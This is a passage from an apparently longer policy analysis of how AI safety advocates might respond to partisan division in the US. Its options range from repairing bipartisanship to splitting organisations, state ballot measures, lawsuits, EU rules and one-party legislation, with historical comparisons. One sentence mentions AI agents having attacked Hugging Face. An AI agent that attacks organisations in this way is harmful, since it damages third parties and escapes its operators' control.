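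The attack could still have worked on politicians. A Republican legislator who reads that the president considers Anthropic an enemy may avoid any bill the company supports, and no poll would show that.

The quarrel might have happened even if Anthropic had hired more Republicans and Amodei had kept his vote to himself. The White House also opposed Fiefia, a Republican without Anthropic's record. A safety group can avoid giving its opponents grounds for criticism, but a president who dislikes regulation can oppose it anyway.

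### Repairing, splitting or moving elsewhere

Planners should decide in advance what would count as failure, since people who have spent years courting both parties will be slow to admit that neutrality hasn't worked. For example, planners might give up on neutrality in Congress if no Republican sponsors a binding safety bill for two years and the gap between the parties in support for the planners' own proposal stays above 30 points in three consecutive surveys. At the end of 2026, neutrality had not failed the first of these tests.

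Repair is the easiest response if the group caused the problem itself. It can drop an unrelated cause, replace a spokesperson, or bring in a sponsor from the party it has offended and let that sponsor change the bill. Repair works less well against an opponent who gains from the quarrel. Amodei's list of shared aims didn't stop the administration from blacklisting his company four months later. The two sides met in September, but by then AI agents had attacked Hugging Face and the elections were five weeks away, which probably mattered more than anything the company had said.

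A movement can also split into organisations that each speak to one side. Campaigners for shorter prison sentences did this with some success. From 2010 a conservative group called Right on Crime argued that prisons cost taxpayers too much and did too little to prevent crime, while organisations on the left talked about racial injustice. Both wanted many of the same changes. In December 2018 the Senate voted 87 to 12 for the First Step Act, which shortened some federal sentences, and Trump signed it.

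Those groups had separate histories and meant what they said. AI safety groups that share donors would find it harder to prove the same about themselves. Groups that split also need to support the same text eventually, or each will pull its own party towards a different bill. A split makes more sense when people already disagree about why AI needs rules than when a single team sets up a right-wing version of itself.

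Another response is to pause work in Congress and turn to the states, about half of which let citizens put a law on the ballot. The data-centre votes show that ballot measures can avoid a party-line split, though whether to block a local data centre is a much simpler question than how to audit a model. The industry would spend heavily against a safety measure, and a federal law could override it even if it passed.

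Lawsuits can sometimes win restrictions that Congress won't pass. In June 1998 a large tobacco bill died in the Senate because only 57 senators voted to end debate, three fewer than it needed. That November, 46 states settled their lawsuits against the main cigarette companies, which agreed to pay about $206 billion over 25 years and to stop advertising on billboards. Attorneys general of both parties signed the settlement. But the states could sue because smokers had already fallen ill and the public had paid for their care. A lawsuit over an AI catastrophe would likewise come after the harm.

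Other countries are a large enough market to influence American companies. The European Union already requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce severe risks. In Lundgren and Tallberg's survey, people in Britain and Germany had some of the strongest preferences for safety over innovation. A developer that builds safeguards for Europe may find it simpler to use them everywhere, but it can instead sell Europeans a weaker model or none. An American group that campaigns for EU rules would be asking Republicans to trust a regulator that most of them distrust.

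### Accepting one party's support

The remaining choice is to stop seeking support from the other party and help one party pass the law. People who favour this can point to important laws that passed that way. The Affordable Care Act, which extended health insurance to millions of Americans, became law in March 2010 without a single Republican vote. The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022, which covered clean energy and drug prices, passed the Senate only because the vice president broke a tie. In Britain, the Conservatives voted against the bill that created the National Health Service in 1946. Waiting for agreement would have delayed these laws by years, and their supporters might have got much weaker versions or nothing.

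These cases are famous partly because they are unusual. James Curry and Frances Lee found in their 2020 book *The Limits of Party* that majorities in Congress still pass most of their laws, including major ones, with substantial support from the minority. One-party laws also hurt the majority party in elections. NPR describes the 66 House seats that Republicans captured in 2010 as a backlash against the health law.

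The real test of a law passed by one party is whether the other repeals it after taking power, and such laws have lasted better than might be expected. When Republicans held the presidency and both chambers in 2017, they tried to repeal the Affordable Care Act and failed in the Senate by 49 votes to 51, though they later removed the tax penalty for going without insurance. The law has since become more popular. In 2025 Republicans ended many of the Inflation Reduction Act's clean-energy tax credits early but left Medicare's new power to negotiate drug prices in place. In Britain, the Conservatives kept the National Health Service when they returned to office in 1951.

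What survived had beneficiaries who would have noticed the loss. Someone whose insurance pays for cancer treatment has a strong reason to call a senator. A safety law helps mainly by preventing accidents, so nobody knows whose life it saved, while the companies that bear its costs know what they are paying. In this respect, a safety law is more like Biden's 2023 order, which hardly anyone missed, than like health insurance.

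A safety law passed with only one party's support might gain defenders over time. Audit firms would want to keep their business, and developers that had paid for compliance might prefer a familiar law to a new fight. The filibuster would also help protect the law from repeal. But a hostile administration can cut the staff who enforce a law without repealing it, so a bill likely to get only one party's support should also let states or private citizens enforce it.

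How long the law has to last depends on the timing of the danger. If the riskiest period comes within a few years, a statute that survives one presidential term could be enough, and a planner might rightly prefer a strong one-party law now to a bipartisan one in 2033. But a plan like *AI 2040* needs several administrations in a row to keep the same bargain with China, which no single party can guarantee.

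This argument has little practical use in Congress before Trump leaves office in January 2029. Boston 25 News' *Election 2026* (2026) quotes him saying after the elections, "I have total veto power, so they have to come to us". A planner can still work with Democrats in the states they control. But a planner who gave up on Republicans in Washington would abandon a party most of whose voters want more regulation, in return for bills that Trump can veto.
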